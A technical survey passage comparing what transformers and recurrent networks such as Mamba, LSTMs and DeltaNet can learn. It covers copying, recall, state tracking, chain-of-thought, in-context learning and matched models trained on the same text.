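A transformer avoids the bound because its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies by looking up n-grams, or runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. To choose the next token, it takes the last $n$ tokens, finds the same run in the original and outputs the token that followed it. The method fails only if a run of $n$ tokens occurs twice in the original. In a random string, the chance of such a repeat is below $L^2 D^{-n}$, which is less than 1% for an alphabet of $D = 26$ letters, a string of length $L = 300$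 and $n = 5$.

Since this chance falls exponentially as $n$ grows, the transformer's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length, while a recurrent network's state must grow in proportion to the length. The transformer therefore needs far fewer weights but not much less memory, because it still stores keys and values for every token. By the counting argument, no model could copy random strings with much less memory than this.

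The bound alone can't explain why a recurrent model fails at a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries $\log_2 50{,}000$, or about 15.6 bits. Each Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid has 30 heads with a state matrix of 96 by 192, which makes about 0.55 million numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 8.8 million bits, enough in principle for about 560,000 random tokens in one layer. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledged the same problem, noting that even 1,000 numbers of 32 bits could hold 2,000 tokens. These figures are upper limits, since a trained network won't use every bit of every number.

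### What networks learn to copy

Jelassi and colleagues therefore tested what networks learn in practice. They trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million weights, and the largest LSTM they could get to train, with about 40 million. On random strings of up to 300 letters, the LSTM didn't learn to copy at all, and the transformers learned from about a hundredth of the examples that the best recurrent model needed.

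In a second experiment, they trained the models on strings of up to 50 letters, which every model learned to copy perfectly, and then tested them on longer strings. As the strings got longer, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined more slowly. The transformers' results depended heavily on how they encoded position. One whose encoding limits some attention heads to a few recent tokens copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly. It seemed to use the n-gram method, because planting a repeated run of four letters or fewer had little effect on its accuracy, which began to fall when the run had five or more.

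Recurrent networks are very sensitive to the order of information. In another task, the models had to find a short run of letters in a longer string and report what followed it. Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on strings longer than those in training when the run came after the string, but they generalized perfectly when it came first, since they could check each part of the string as it arrived and ignore whatever didn't match. *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) describes a remedy from earlier work that relies on the same effect, which is to repeat the whole prompt. This improves a recurrent language model's recall because the model already has the question on the second reading.

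Jelassi and colleagues also compared two existing families of language models, the Pythia transformers and Mamba, at similar sizes. Both families were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, and the Mamba models generally had slightly lower loss. Yet the smallest transformer (410 million weights) was better than the largest Mamba (2.8 billion) at looking up a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. Betker expected nearly this pair of models to respond alike, but their outputs clearly differ on these prompts. However, Betker's prediction was about average responses, and phone books make up very little of ordinary text.

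### How tuning and shape affect recall

Some of the gap comes from how researchers train the networks. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) reports more than 3,000 training runs on copying and on a recall task. In the recall task, the network receives pairs such as "K 4, R 8, B 1" and must then give the values for several of the keys. Transformers solved it across a wide range of learning rates, which set the size of each weight update. Mamba's accuracy was close to zero at most learning rates and nearly perfect within a narrow range.

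An earlier study had concluded that recurrent models need a hidden vector about as wide as the sequence is long, but it had tried only a few widely spaced learning rates, which could miss this window. With finer tuning, Mamba solved the task at much smaller widths. DeltaNet, a linear RNN that uses the delta rule without a decay factor, was about as easy to tune as a transformer, so not all recurrent networks are hard to tune. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that Mamba is hard to tune because its decay factors shrink the training signal from distant tokens.

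A network's depth and width also affect how well it copies. Okpekpe and Orvieto compared three models with 150 million weights each on the copying task. A transformer with 12 layers and a Mamba model with 12 wide layers both reached 100% accuracy, while a Mamba model with 24 narrower layers reached 16%. Widening a recurrent network enlarges its state. A comparison that matches only the number of weights can therefore show a large gap between the architectures or none.

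With a single layer, the ranking on the recall task reverses, with the transformer scoring 2% and Mamba 99%. Transformers usually perform this kind of recall with an induction head, which requires two layers. In the earlier layer, one attention head adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector. A head in a later layer can then find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve the token that followed it. When Okpekpe and Orvieto let the single-layer transformer mix each token with its neighbours before attention, its score rose to 99%. Proofs and experimental results for one-layer networks therefore may not hold for deeper ones.

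### How much of the state networks use

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how many pairs linear RNNs can learn to recall. The number of pairs grew in proportion to $S$, the number of entries in the state, and was about $S/32$ when there were 4,096 possible values. Changing the number of weights while keeping $S$ fixed made comparatively little difference. A choice among 4,096 values carries 12 bits, so the networks recovered about 0.4 bits per state entry, far less than an entry could hold.

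For a larger vocabulary, the ratio was about $S/36$. From this, Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted that one layer of the size used in their language models could recall about 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers with up to 4,096 pairs in a text of 16,000 tokens. A DeltaNet layer recalled 3,442 of them, and a layer with the simple additive update recalled 3,018. At the same ratio, a Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid could recall about 15,000 pairs. This rough extrapolation gives a more realistic limit than the 560,000 tokens from the counting argument.

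Ordinary training on text doesn't reliably teach a model to copy from its context. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained language models of about 340 million weights that differed only in the layer that mixes information between tokens. The transformer learned to copy, but a representative linear RNN didn't do so reliably until it was fine-tuned on copying, after which it could reproduce long passages accurately. Only about 1.7% of tokens in their web text completed a rare word pair that had already appeared in the same context, so recall has little influence on the average loss.

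They tested this explanation by changing the last 20% of training. They repeated sentences within the text and gave more weight to tokens that are easier to predict from a longer context. Both changes improved recall but made general language modelling slightly worse. The architecture and the number of training tokens stayed the same. So, at least at this scale, the linear RNN could represent a function much closer to the transformer's than the one it had learned from the same text.

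### The five-object swap problem

A different ball sits under each of five cups. Someone swaps two cups at a time, then asks which ball is where. Tracking the values of five variables as a computer program repeatedly swaps them is the same problem. The obvious solution, which an LSTM can use, is to remember the current arrangement and update it after each swap.

Theorists often study a close relative, the A5 word problem. A5 is the set of 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The input is a list of these rearrangements, and the task is to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as the whole list. The order matters, because swapping objects 1 and 2 and then objects 2 and 3 gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order. Parity is much easier in this respect, because a network can count the ones in any order. With four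 objects or fewer, the problem can be solved in a fixed number of counting steps, but no such method is known for five.

Complexity theory makes this distinction precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at every input length, using gates that can take any number of inputs and check whether most of them are on. The class NC1 allows only gates with a few inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. In both classes, the number of gates can grow only polynomially with the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

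A transformer resembles a TC0 circuit because its number of layers is fixed and its attention takes a weighted average over any number of tokens. Merrill and colleagues summarize proofs that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0 when it answers directly. The swap problem on five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. If a transformer of fixed depth could solve it at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Most theorists believe the classes differ, but this is unproven, and the claim that transformers can't solve the problem depends on it.

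The claim is also about every possible length, so it does not rule out success at the lengths that occur in practice. A network can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, which turns 1,024 of them into 512, then 256, and after ten rounds into one. Doubling the length adds only one round. If each round takes one or two layers, a few dozen layers could be enough for thousands of rearrangements. *On the “Induction Bias” in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that trained transformers track state with parallel methods like this.

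### Mamba's limit and negative eigenvalues

Recurrence alone does not remove the limit. Mamba's update multiplies each entry of the old state by its own factor, which is the same as multiplying the state by a diagonal matrix. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, so they cannot represent swaps, where the order matters. They also cannot move content from one entry to another. Merrill and colleagues point to a 2024 proof that Mamba, like transformers, can solve only problems in TC0.

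In DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, the matrix is not diagonal. Apart from the decay factor, their update multiplies the old state by $I - \beta k k^\top$, where $k$ is the current key. In the original design, $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Merrill and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the key $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The matrix at $\beta = 1$ is on the left, and the one at $\beta = 2$ is on the right:

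$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

If two entries of the state are 3 and 7, the left matrix turns both into 5, erasing the difference between them. The right matrix swaps them. The matrices differ in their eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales vectors that stay on the same line. The swap matrix has an eigenvalue of $-1$ because it reverses the sign of the difference between the two entries. In the original design, this eigenvalue is $1 - \beta$, which is never negative because $\beta$ is at most 1. Letting $\beta$ go up to 2 allows negative values, and Grazzi and colleagues showed in 2025 that linear RNNs can then track states they could not track before.

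Olmo Hybrid includes this change, but Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 do not. Two hybrids with nearly the same recurrent layers can therefore differ in which functions those layers can represent.

Merrill and colleagues tested the theory on artificial programs. As the number of variable swaps grew, a transformer's accuracy fell quickly, while a linear RNN with negative eigenvalues and a hybrid stayed nearly perfect. When the task was to look up one bit in a long list, the linear RNN got worse as the list grew, but the transformer and the hybrid did not. A third task required both skills. The program swapped five pointers into a list, and the model then had to report the bit at one of them. Only the hybrid remained accurate on long inputs.

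They also proved that a hybrid can solve the combined task at every length and that neither architecture can do so alone. The transformer can't track the pointers (assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ), and the recurrent network can't store the list. A hybrid needs to switch between the two kinds of layer only once, and either kind can come first.

### How much data state tracking takes

A transformer might still learn to track state well enough if its training data covered every input length it would be used on. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much data this takes. Their main task was modular addition, in which a network reads a list of numbers from 0 to $m - 1$ and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by $m$. The network only has to track the remainder so far, which has $m$ possible values, so $m$ sets the size of the state. When $m = 2$, the task is parity.

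The researchers compared a six-layer transformer based on GPT-2, a single-layer LSTM and a "dense" linear RNN, whose update can multiply the state by any matrix. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs (three learning rates and five seeds) learned the task almost perfectly. The test lists were new but had the same range of lengths as the training lists. The whole study took more than 190,000 training runs.

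The training data came in three formats. In the first, the network had to produce only the final answer. In the second, it wrote all the running totals after reading the whole list. In the third, it output each running total as soon as it read the corresponding number. The table gives the number of training lists needed for addition modulo 5 when list lengths varied from 2 to a maximum. A dash means no run succeeded even with the largest training set.

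| Training format | Architecture | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Transformer | 2,600 | – | – | – |
| | LSTM | 387 | 707 | – | – |
| | Dense linear RNN | 118 | 285 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Totals after the list | Transformer | 148 | 1,100 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| | LSTM | 2,000 | 28,400 | 68,100 | 2.1 million |
| | Dense linear RNN | 1,500 | 19,500 | – | – |
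| Totals alongside the list | Transformer | 671 | 14,500 | 2 million | – |
| | LSTM | 153 | 107 | 80 | 47 |
| | Dense linear RNN | 24 | 17 | 10 | 10 |

With totals alongside the list, the recurrent networks needed fewer lists as the lists got longer, since each list then contained more examples of the same step. The number the transformer needed rose steeply with list length, and it also rose faster with the size of the state than it did for the recurrent networks. For lists of up to 10 numbers in this format, the LSTM needed 4 lists for parity and 19,400 for addition modulo 100. The transformer needed 313 for parity and 190,900 for addition modulo 20, and it never learned addition modulo 50.

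The dense linear RNN seems to have learned the addition table once and applied it at every step. When Ebrahimi and colleagues built the training set from the shortest lists upwards, with lengths of up to 10, the network needed about 100 lists for addition modulo 10, 2,500 modulo 50 and 10,000 modulo 100. These counts match the number of entries in each addition table (10², 50² and 100²), which is about how many lists a network learning this way would need.

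### Whether lengths share a solution

To test directly whether a network reuses what it learns, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a sharing factor. They trained a separate network for each length $n$, added up the numbers of lists $N_n$ that these networks needed, and divided the sum by the number that a single network needed to learn all the lengths together:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

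A value well above 1 means that examples of one length help with the others. A value near 1 means that the network learns each length separately, and below 1 the lengths interfere with one another. These are the results for addition modulo 5 with lengths of up to 10:

| Training format | Transformer | LSTM | Dense linear RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.82 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| Totals after the list | 0.28 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
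| Totals alongside the list | 1.12 | 4.10 | 9.83 |

The transformer's lowest value comes from the format that suited it best. It needed only 30 lists when every list had 10 numbers, but 1,100 when the lengths varied from 2 to 10. Ebrahimi and colleagues found the same pattern when the networks had to combine rearrangements of five objects. Order matters in that task, unlike in addition, so the result does not depend on order being irrelevant.

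They also tested the trained networks on lists twice as long as any in training. The transformers scored about chance in every setting. With totals alongside the list, the recurrent networks were nearly perfect in most settings. So on these tasks the architectures can agree on every length in the training data and disagree almost completely on longer lists, because the training loss does not constrain their outputs there.

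Some of the transformer's difficulty may come from how GPT-2 encodes position. It learns a separate vector for each position, so the vectors for positions beyond the longest training list are untrained. Jelassi and colleagues saw large differences between position encodings on copying, and a different encoding might also share more across lengths here. A two-layer transformer showed similar trends, but it used the same kind of encoding. Modular addition also suits a network that carries a state forward, much as copying suits attention.

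### Chain-of-thought

Writing the totals after the list is a simple form of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. This helps a transformer because each total it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so it only has to look up the previous total and the next number and add them. The TC0 limit doesn't apply because it concerns a single pass through the layers, and the number of passes now grows with the list.

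For a recurrent network, the same format turns state tracking into a test of memory. The network has computed all the totals by the end of the list, but it must then start again from the beginning, so its state has to contain the whole list. For lists of up to 30 numbers, the LSTM needed 2.1 million examples when the totals came after the list and 47 examples when they were alongside it, although the calculation is the same in both cases.

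Ebrahimi and colleagues connect this to *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, ICLR 2025), which showed that chain-of-thought does not close the gap for recurrent networks. Extra steps lengthen the text without enlarging the network's state, so they can't recover information the network has lost. Adding one attention layer removes this limitation. In practice, chain-of-thought makes up for a transformer's limited depth but not for a recurrent network's limited memory.

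### In-context learning with recurrent networks

In-context learning seems to depend on both recall and computation, and researchers have changed their minds about whether recurrent networks can do it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the label of a ninth handwritten character after eight labeled ones. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorize the labels in its weights. In 90% of the sequences, the ninth character's type had already appeared three times, so the network could instead look back at the earlier label.

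The next test used two new characters with randomly assigned labels, so memorized labels were useless. Transformers could learn the new labels from the examples. Ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs of the same depth, width and number of weights never did better than chance, even after an extensive search over training settings. The recurrent networks were also worse at memorizing labels, so a simple preference for memorizing can't explain their failure.

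In *Is attention required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) trained thirteen architectures on simpler tasks, such as fitting a line to the examples in the prompt, under a much wider range of conditions. The correct rule changed with every prompt, so memorizing couldn't help. All thirteen architectures learned the easy versions of these tasks in their best runs. Some of the classical recurrent networks came close to the modern models, but only with a few combinations of settings.

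Lee and colleagues also repeated the character experiment, with 1,512 training runs. On average, the recurrent networks still memorized the labels and failed on new characters. But in their best runs, an ordinary recurrent network, an LSTM and a related gated network all learned in context, contrary to what Chan and colleagues had found. So recurrent networks can learn this function from this data, but rarely do. RetNet, a linear RNN that was among the best on the simpler tasks, learned in context in only 2 of 108 runs.

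When only half of the training sequences repeated the final character's type, the study's Llama 2-style transformer strongly tended to use in-context learning, but its GPT-2-style transformer did not. Lee and colleagues suspect that position encoding caused the difference. A difference between one transformer and one recurrent network on a task like this may therefore have little to do with attention or recurrence.

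Harder tasks separate the architectures more clearly. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested networks on prompts that each contained 10 to 20 strings from a new artificial language, generated by a random automaton (a machine that moves between a few states and emits a symbol at each move). The networks had to predict which symbols could come next. Transformers did much better than recurrent and convolutional networks. Unless trained on very large datasets, most of the others did worse than a simple program that counts n-grams in the prompt. On an easy recall task, all but one of the architectures succeeded after 5,000 training examples.

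The transformers' lead is surprising because these languages belong to a family that includes some languages transformers are thought unable to recognize at every length. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the lead to the method the transformers learned. Some attention heads, which they call n-gram heads, found where the last two symbols had appeared together earlier in the prompt and attended to the symbol that came next. This extends the induction head from one matching symbol to two.

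The transformers' predictions support this. After 2,500 training examples, a 12-layer transformer's predictions were closer to those of a program that uses the last two symbols (average total variation distance 0.21) than to the true probabilities (0.36). A 2-layer transformer was closer to a program that uses only the last symbol. The transformers had therefore learned approximations that attention makes easy, and the approximation depended on the transformer's depth.

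Akyürek and colleagues then built fixed n-gram heads into the other architectures. The heads improved the recurrent networks' results on the artificial languages. They also helped with ordinary text, lowering perplexity by as much as 6.7%, or about 0.07 nats of loss, in models with 340 million weights.

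## Small language models of different architectures trained on the same text

Each artificial task in the previous section isolates one skill, such as copying or state tracking, so it can make two architectures look more different than they are on ordinary text. Ordinary text mixes many skills, and a model can predict much of it from word frequency and the last few words. To measure how much architectures differ on ordinary text, researchers have trained small models on the same text and compared the probabilities the models gave the same words.

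### The Parc models

Michaelov and colleagues ran the best-controlled experiment of this kind, which produced the correlation of 0.93 mentioned earlier. They trained 18 "parallel architecture" (Parc) models: six Pythia-style transformers with 160 million weights each, six Mamba models with 130 million and six RWKV models with 169 million. The three models that shared a seed were trained on the text in the same order. All 18 used the same tokenizer and were trained for 4,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Settings such as the learning rate followed each architecture's original recipe where possible, so they were not identical across architectures.

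In the main comparison, each model predicted one word in each of about 78,000 sentences absent from its training text. The word was the fifth or later, and the model was given only the words before it in that sentence. Michaelov and colleagues left out sentences with a capital letter anywhere after the first word, which removed most names. The test therefore hardly measures the abilities that separated the architectures in the previous section, such as retrieving a name or number from far back in a text.

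From step 80 onwards, the correlation was at least 0.93 both between seeds of one architecture and between architectures. The paper's appendix plots the correlation for every pair of models, but only as colours. It doesn't state how much lower the correlations are between architectures than between seeds, which would be the most informative number. Michaelov and colleagues released all 1,314 checkpoints (saved copies of the models from different points in training), so other researchers could calculate this difference. They could also calculate KL divergences, because the models share a tokenizer.

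Models trained from different seeds can also become more similar during training, as the larger Pythia models did. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a conference talk, described models of 1.7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting weights, the order of their data or the subset of data they saw. Their output distributions differed, but less as training went on.

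### Three phases of learning

Michaelov and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much of a model's behaviour simple rules can explain. They tested three. The first is a word's frequency in the training text, also called its unigram probability. The second is its 5-gram probability, which comes from counting how often the word follows the previous four. (If the training text doesn't contain that run of words, the estimate uses a shorter run and multiplies the result by 0.4 for each word dropped.) The third is semantic similarity, which compares a vector for the word's meaning with the average vector of the words before it. At each checkpoint they fitted a linear regression:

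$$\ln q(w \mid c) \approx a + b_1 \ln p_1(w) + b_5 \ln p_5(w \mid c) + b_s\,\mathrm{sim}(w, c)$$

Here $q$ is the language model's probability for word $w$ in context $c$, $p_1$ and $p_5$ are the unigram and 5-gram probabilities, and the coefficients $b$ measure how strongly the model's predictions follow each rule. The coefficients went through the same three phases in every architecture:

- In the first phase, the coefficient for word frequency rises sharply from about zero, and the one for semantic similarity rises with it. The 5-gram coefficient dips slightly below zero.
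- In the second phase, the frequency coefficient falls while the 5-gram coefficient climbs.
- In the third phase, the coefficients change more slowly and begin to settle.

Simple correlations between a model's predictions and n-gram probabilities show the same process in more detail. The predictions first come to resemble unigram probabilities, then 2-gram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams, and they become less similar to those of shorter n-grams as they become more similar to those of longer ones. This order is the same across the models, though the timing differs somewhat.

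When the influence of word frequency is at its peak, the three rules together explain 86% to 98% of the variance in a model's log-probabilities, depending on the model. The share then drops, but from step 40 onwards it never falls below half in any of the Parc models. It also stays above half late in training in much larger Pythia transformers, with up to 12 billion parameters. Even late in training, the models give common words more probability than the 5-gram counts justify. The argument from the minimum loss left open the possibility that two models far from the minimum agree because they make the same mistakes. Predicting from frequency alone is one such mistake, and all three architectures make it early in training.

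Michaelov and colleagues conclude that next-word prediction may be the largest factor in these phases, and "perhaps the decisive one". The choice of training text had little effect. The phases also appeared in transformers trained on the Pile, and for models trained on either the Pile or OpenWebText, the regressions fitted about equally well with n-gram counts from the other corpus. So part of what the Parc models have in common is probably general English, which models trained on different texts would share too. This makes the high correlation weaker evidence for Betker's claim that the particular dataset determines what a model learns.

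### What a correlation of 0.93 shows

Since all the models follow the same three rules to a large extent, they would correlate strongly even if they agreed on nothing else. A short calculation shows how strongly. Suppose that the rules explain a share $R^2$ of the variance in each of two models, and that both models weight the rules in the same way. The rest of each model's variance is a remainder, which the regression makes uncorrelated with the rules. If the two remainders have a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between the models is

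$$r = R^2 + (1 - R^2)\,\rho$$

With unrelated remainders, $\rho$ is zero and the correlation is simply $R^2$. Solving for $\rho$ gives the agreement beyond the three rules that an observed correlation implies:

$$\rho = \frac{r - R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

The table applies this to a correlation of 0.93.

| Share of variance explained by the rules | Correlation if the remainders are unrelated | Correlation of remainders implied by $r = 0.93$ |
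|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |

Early in training, the correlation may therefore show little about whether the models are similar beyond the rules. If the rules explain 93% of the variance, two models have a correlation of 0.93 even if the remainders are unrelated. At 98%, the correlation is at least 0.96, even if the remainders are exact opposites.

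Late in training, the models probably agree on much that the three rules leave out. The paper plots the late values of $R^2$ for the Parc models without printing them, but it states a minimum of 0.5. At that minimum, the correlation between remainders would be at least 0.86. If $R^2$ were 0.7, this lower bound would fall to 0.77. If the architectures weighted the three rules somewhat differently, the remainders would have to agree even more closely to produce the same overall correlation.

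This extra agreement may have a simple explanation. The regression includes only 1-grams and 5-grams and assumes straight-line relationships, so a shared tendency to follow 2-grams, or a curved effect of frequency, would also end up in the remainders. To find out whether the architectures agree on grammar or meaning, researchers would first have to add more simple predictors and see how much agreement is left.

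A correlation of 0.93 also allows for sizeable disagreements on individual words. If two models' log-probabilities have the same average and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between them is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)} \approx 0.37\,\sigma$$

If the standard deviation were 3 nats, for example, the typical difference would be 1.1 nats, so one model would give a word about three times the probability that the other does. The true correlations may be well above 0.93, which would make this difference smaller, but even highly correlated models can have different losses.

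The Parc models are also early in training by ordinary standards. The original Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, 150 times as many, and the Parc models' creators recommend the original Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models on their Hugging Face page for good performance. In the Pythia family, the three rules explain less of the behaviour of larger models late in training. The Parc results therefore can't show whether large models of different architectures learn similar things after this stage. The evidence on that comes from matched models with 7 billion parameters.

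### Learning order in LSTMs and transformers

Earlier work had found the same first steps in classical recurrent networks. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained an LSTM and a GPT-2-style transformer on the same 25.6 million pairs of sentences from books and Wikipedia. They also trained an LSTM and a transformer (BERT) to predict a missing word from the words on both sides. They followed 611 words from a checklist of young children's vocabulary through a million training steps. They counted a word as learned once its average surprisal, or negative log-probability, had fallen halfway from chance to the lowest value the model reached for it.

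In all four models, word frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the model learned a word, compared with about 1% in children. Words such as "and" and "she" came first, and "giraffe" and "popsicle" were among the last. Using KL divergence, Chang and Bergen also found that all four models' predictions first moved towards unigram probabilities, then towards 2-gram probabilities, and then away from both. Relying on frequency made some predictions temporarily worse. For the rare word "lollipop", the LSTM's surprisal rose for a time above the level of random guessing.

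The 2-gram stage is less surprising in an LSTM, which makes each prediction just after reading the previous word, than in a transformer. GPT-2 starts with random position vectors, so nothing in its design favours the adjacent word, but it went through the same stage. Chang and Bergen suggest that the stage may come from the task of language modelling itself. Michaelov and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion.

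However, a shared order of learning is weak evidence that models end up with the same function. The LSTM finished with a perplexity of 54.8 and GPT-2 with 30.2, a difference of about 0.6 nats in loss. The halfway criterion does not reflect this difference because it measures each model against its own best result. Almost any gradual learner would also probably learn frequent words first, because it sees more examples of them. The models differed in size too, with 37 million weights in the LSTM and 108 million in GPT-2. The order of learning itself differed in one respect, as GPT-2 learned words from longer sentences later than their frequency would predict, whereas the LSTM showed no such effect, possibly because it made less use of context.

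*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) examines the order in which models learn grammar. It uses BLiMP, a collection of 67 tests with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. In each pair, the model should give the acceptable sentence, such as "Galileo had talked to Bell", a higher probability than the unacceptable one, such as "This car had talked to Bell". Each checkpoint has a profile of 67 accuracies, one per test. The profiles of a larger and a smaller GPT-2 at equal perplexity had a correlation above 0.9. The two models also agreed closely on individual pairs, with a kappa of 0.83.

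Choshen and colleagues describe the order of learning as stable across architectures, but they have little evidence for recurrent networks. They trained only transformers, and the one LSTM in the comparison was a finished model from earlier work. The profiles of finished models like this one correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with those of the small transformers. The small transformers resembled the LSTM more than they resembled a large GPT-2. Two networks were generally most similar when their average accuracy was about the same, so a model's overall ability seems to have mattered more than its architecture.

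A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences, served as a control. It learned from the same text as the small transformers, but even when its average accuracy matched theirs, its pattern of accuracy across the grammatical tests was not especially similar. The training text alone therefore does not determine which tests a model passes, and the neural networks share some inductive bias that the 5-gram model lacks.

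### Grammar tests and perplexity

Tests of finished models have shown larger differences between architectures. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) gave 34 sets of grammatical tests to models trained on between 1 million and 42 million tokens of newspaper text. One test uses the sentence "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Readers tend to take "kicked" as the main verb and are surprised by "found". Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten" rules out that misreading, so a model that follows the grammar should then give "found" a higher probability. To pass, a model must get several such comparisons right at once, which is hard to do by counting n-grams.

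The architectures included a standard LSTM, an LSTM variant designed to favour nested structure, a GPT-2-style transformer and a recurrent network grammar, which builds a parse tree as it reads. Architecture accounted for more of the variation in scores than the amount of training text did, although the largest training set was about 40 times the size of the smallest. Perplexity did not predict the scores well. On the largest training set, the LSTM had a better perplexity than the recurrent network grammar (57 versus 70) but did worse on the tests.

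Two of these comparisons involve more than a difference in architecture, so the results are weaker evidence than they appear that architectures learn different functions from the same text. The recurrent network grammar learned from sentences with their parse trees, so it had information that the LSTM did not. GPT-2 also scored better than the LSTM, but it used a tokenizer derived from a much larger collection of text, while the other models worked with whole words. When Hu and colleagues retrained GPT-2 on whole words, it still had good perplexity, but its grammar scores fell sharply, so much of its apparent advantage seems to have come from the tokenizer. The Parc models avoid this problem by sharing one tokenizer, but nobody has yet given them tests as demanding as these.

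Which architecture predicted text better overall depended on the amount of training data. The LSTM did better with 1 million tokens, reaching a perplexity of 98 against GPT-2's 530, but GPT-2 did better with 42 million, reaching 32 against the LSTM's 57. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 had too many weights for the smaller training sets. A comparison that uses only a small training set can therefore favour the architecture that would do worse with more data.

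### Human reading and brain responses

Psycholinguists also compare language models by testing how well a model's surprisal predicts people's reactions to the same words. Earlier studies had generally found that transformers predict brain responses better than the older recurrent networks. One explanation was that attention resembles the way people retrieve earlier words from memory. If so, modern recurrent models should also have done worse than transformers.

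*Revenge of the Fallen* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) tested this with 14 models from the Pythia, Mamba and RWKV families, all trained on the Pile and with about 130 million to 3 billion weights. Six of the 12 datasets record the N400, an electrical brain response that reflects how well a reader could predict a word. The other six record reading times, from eye-tracking or tasks in which people press a key to move on.

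On all six N400 datasets, the best-fitting model was recurrent, and Mamba beat Pythia at most sizes. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because with only 14 models per dataset, no difference between architectures remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Results on reading times were mixed. Pythia fitted both eye-tracking datasets better, and its lead over Mamba there remained significant after correction, but the recurrent models did better at most sizes on one of the other reading-time datasets.

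Size had a more consistent effect than architecture. Larger models mostly predicted the N400 better and reading times worse, usually in the same direction across all three families. Part of the remaining difference between families reflected how well each predicts text, since among models of similar size Mamba has the lowest perplexity, followed by Pythia and then RWKV. At a given size or perplexity, the gaps between architectures were small compared with those within one architecture. The older advantage of transformers over LSTMs therefore probably came from being better language models rather than from attention itself.

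This agrees with the Parc results, but the measure is coarse. Two models could fit the human data equally well and still disagree about many individual words, as long as their disagreements were unrelated to how people read.

Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, compared networks by their internal vectors instead of their predictions. They trained LSTMs, GPT-2 and BERT models with one to four layers on the same text, then used the vectors to predict brain scans of 51 people listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. Before training, the LSTMs fitted the scans better than the transformers. Training improved the fit in the same brain regions for every architecture, but it helped the transformers more, and they ended up fitting the scans better than the LSTMs. A model's loss was a poor guide to how well it fitted the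 scans.

### Output distributions in *The Randomness Floor*

One recent study seems to contradict the picture of broad similarity. Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, measured how concentrated a model's predictions are while it generates text. The measure, entropic deviation, compares the entropy $H$ of the next-token distribution with the highest entropy possible for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

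$$\mathrm{ED} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln V}$$

The measure is 0 when every token is equally likely and 1 when the model is certain of the next token. Hryszko compared one Mamba-2 model with three transformers, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Some prompts were ordinary text or code, and others were meaningless, such as random characters or nonsense syllables. Hryszko also varied the temperature, a setting that flattens the next-token distribution when raised.

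| | Mamba-2 | Transformers (average) |
|---|---|---|
| ED with ordinary prompts | 0.670 | 0.338 |
| ED with meaningless prompts | 0.620 | 0.297 |
| Standard deviation of ED within a text | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Change in ED when temperature rises from 0.7 to 1.3 (ordinary prompts) | −45% | +1% to +3% |

The three transformers had nearly the same values, and Mamba-2 had about twice their entropic deviation. Hryszko interprets this as a qualitative difference between the architectures.

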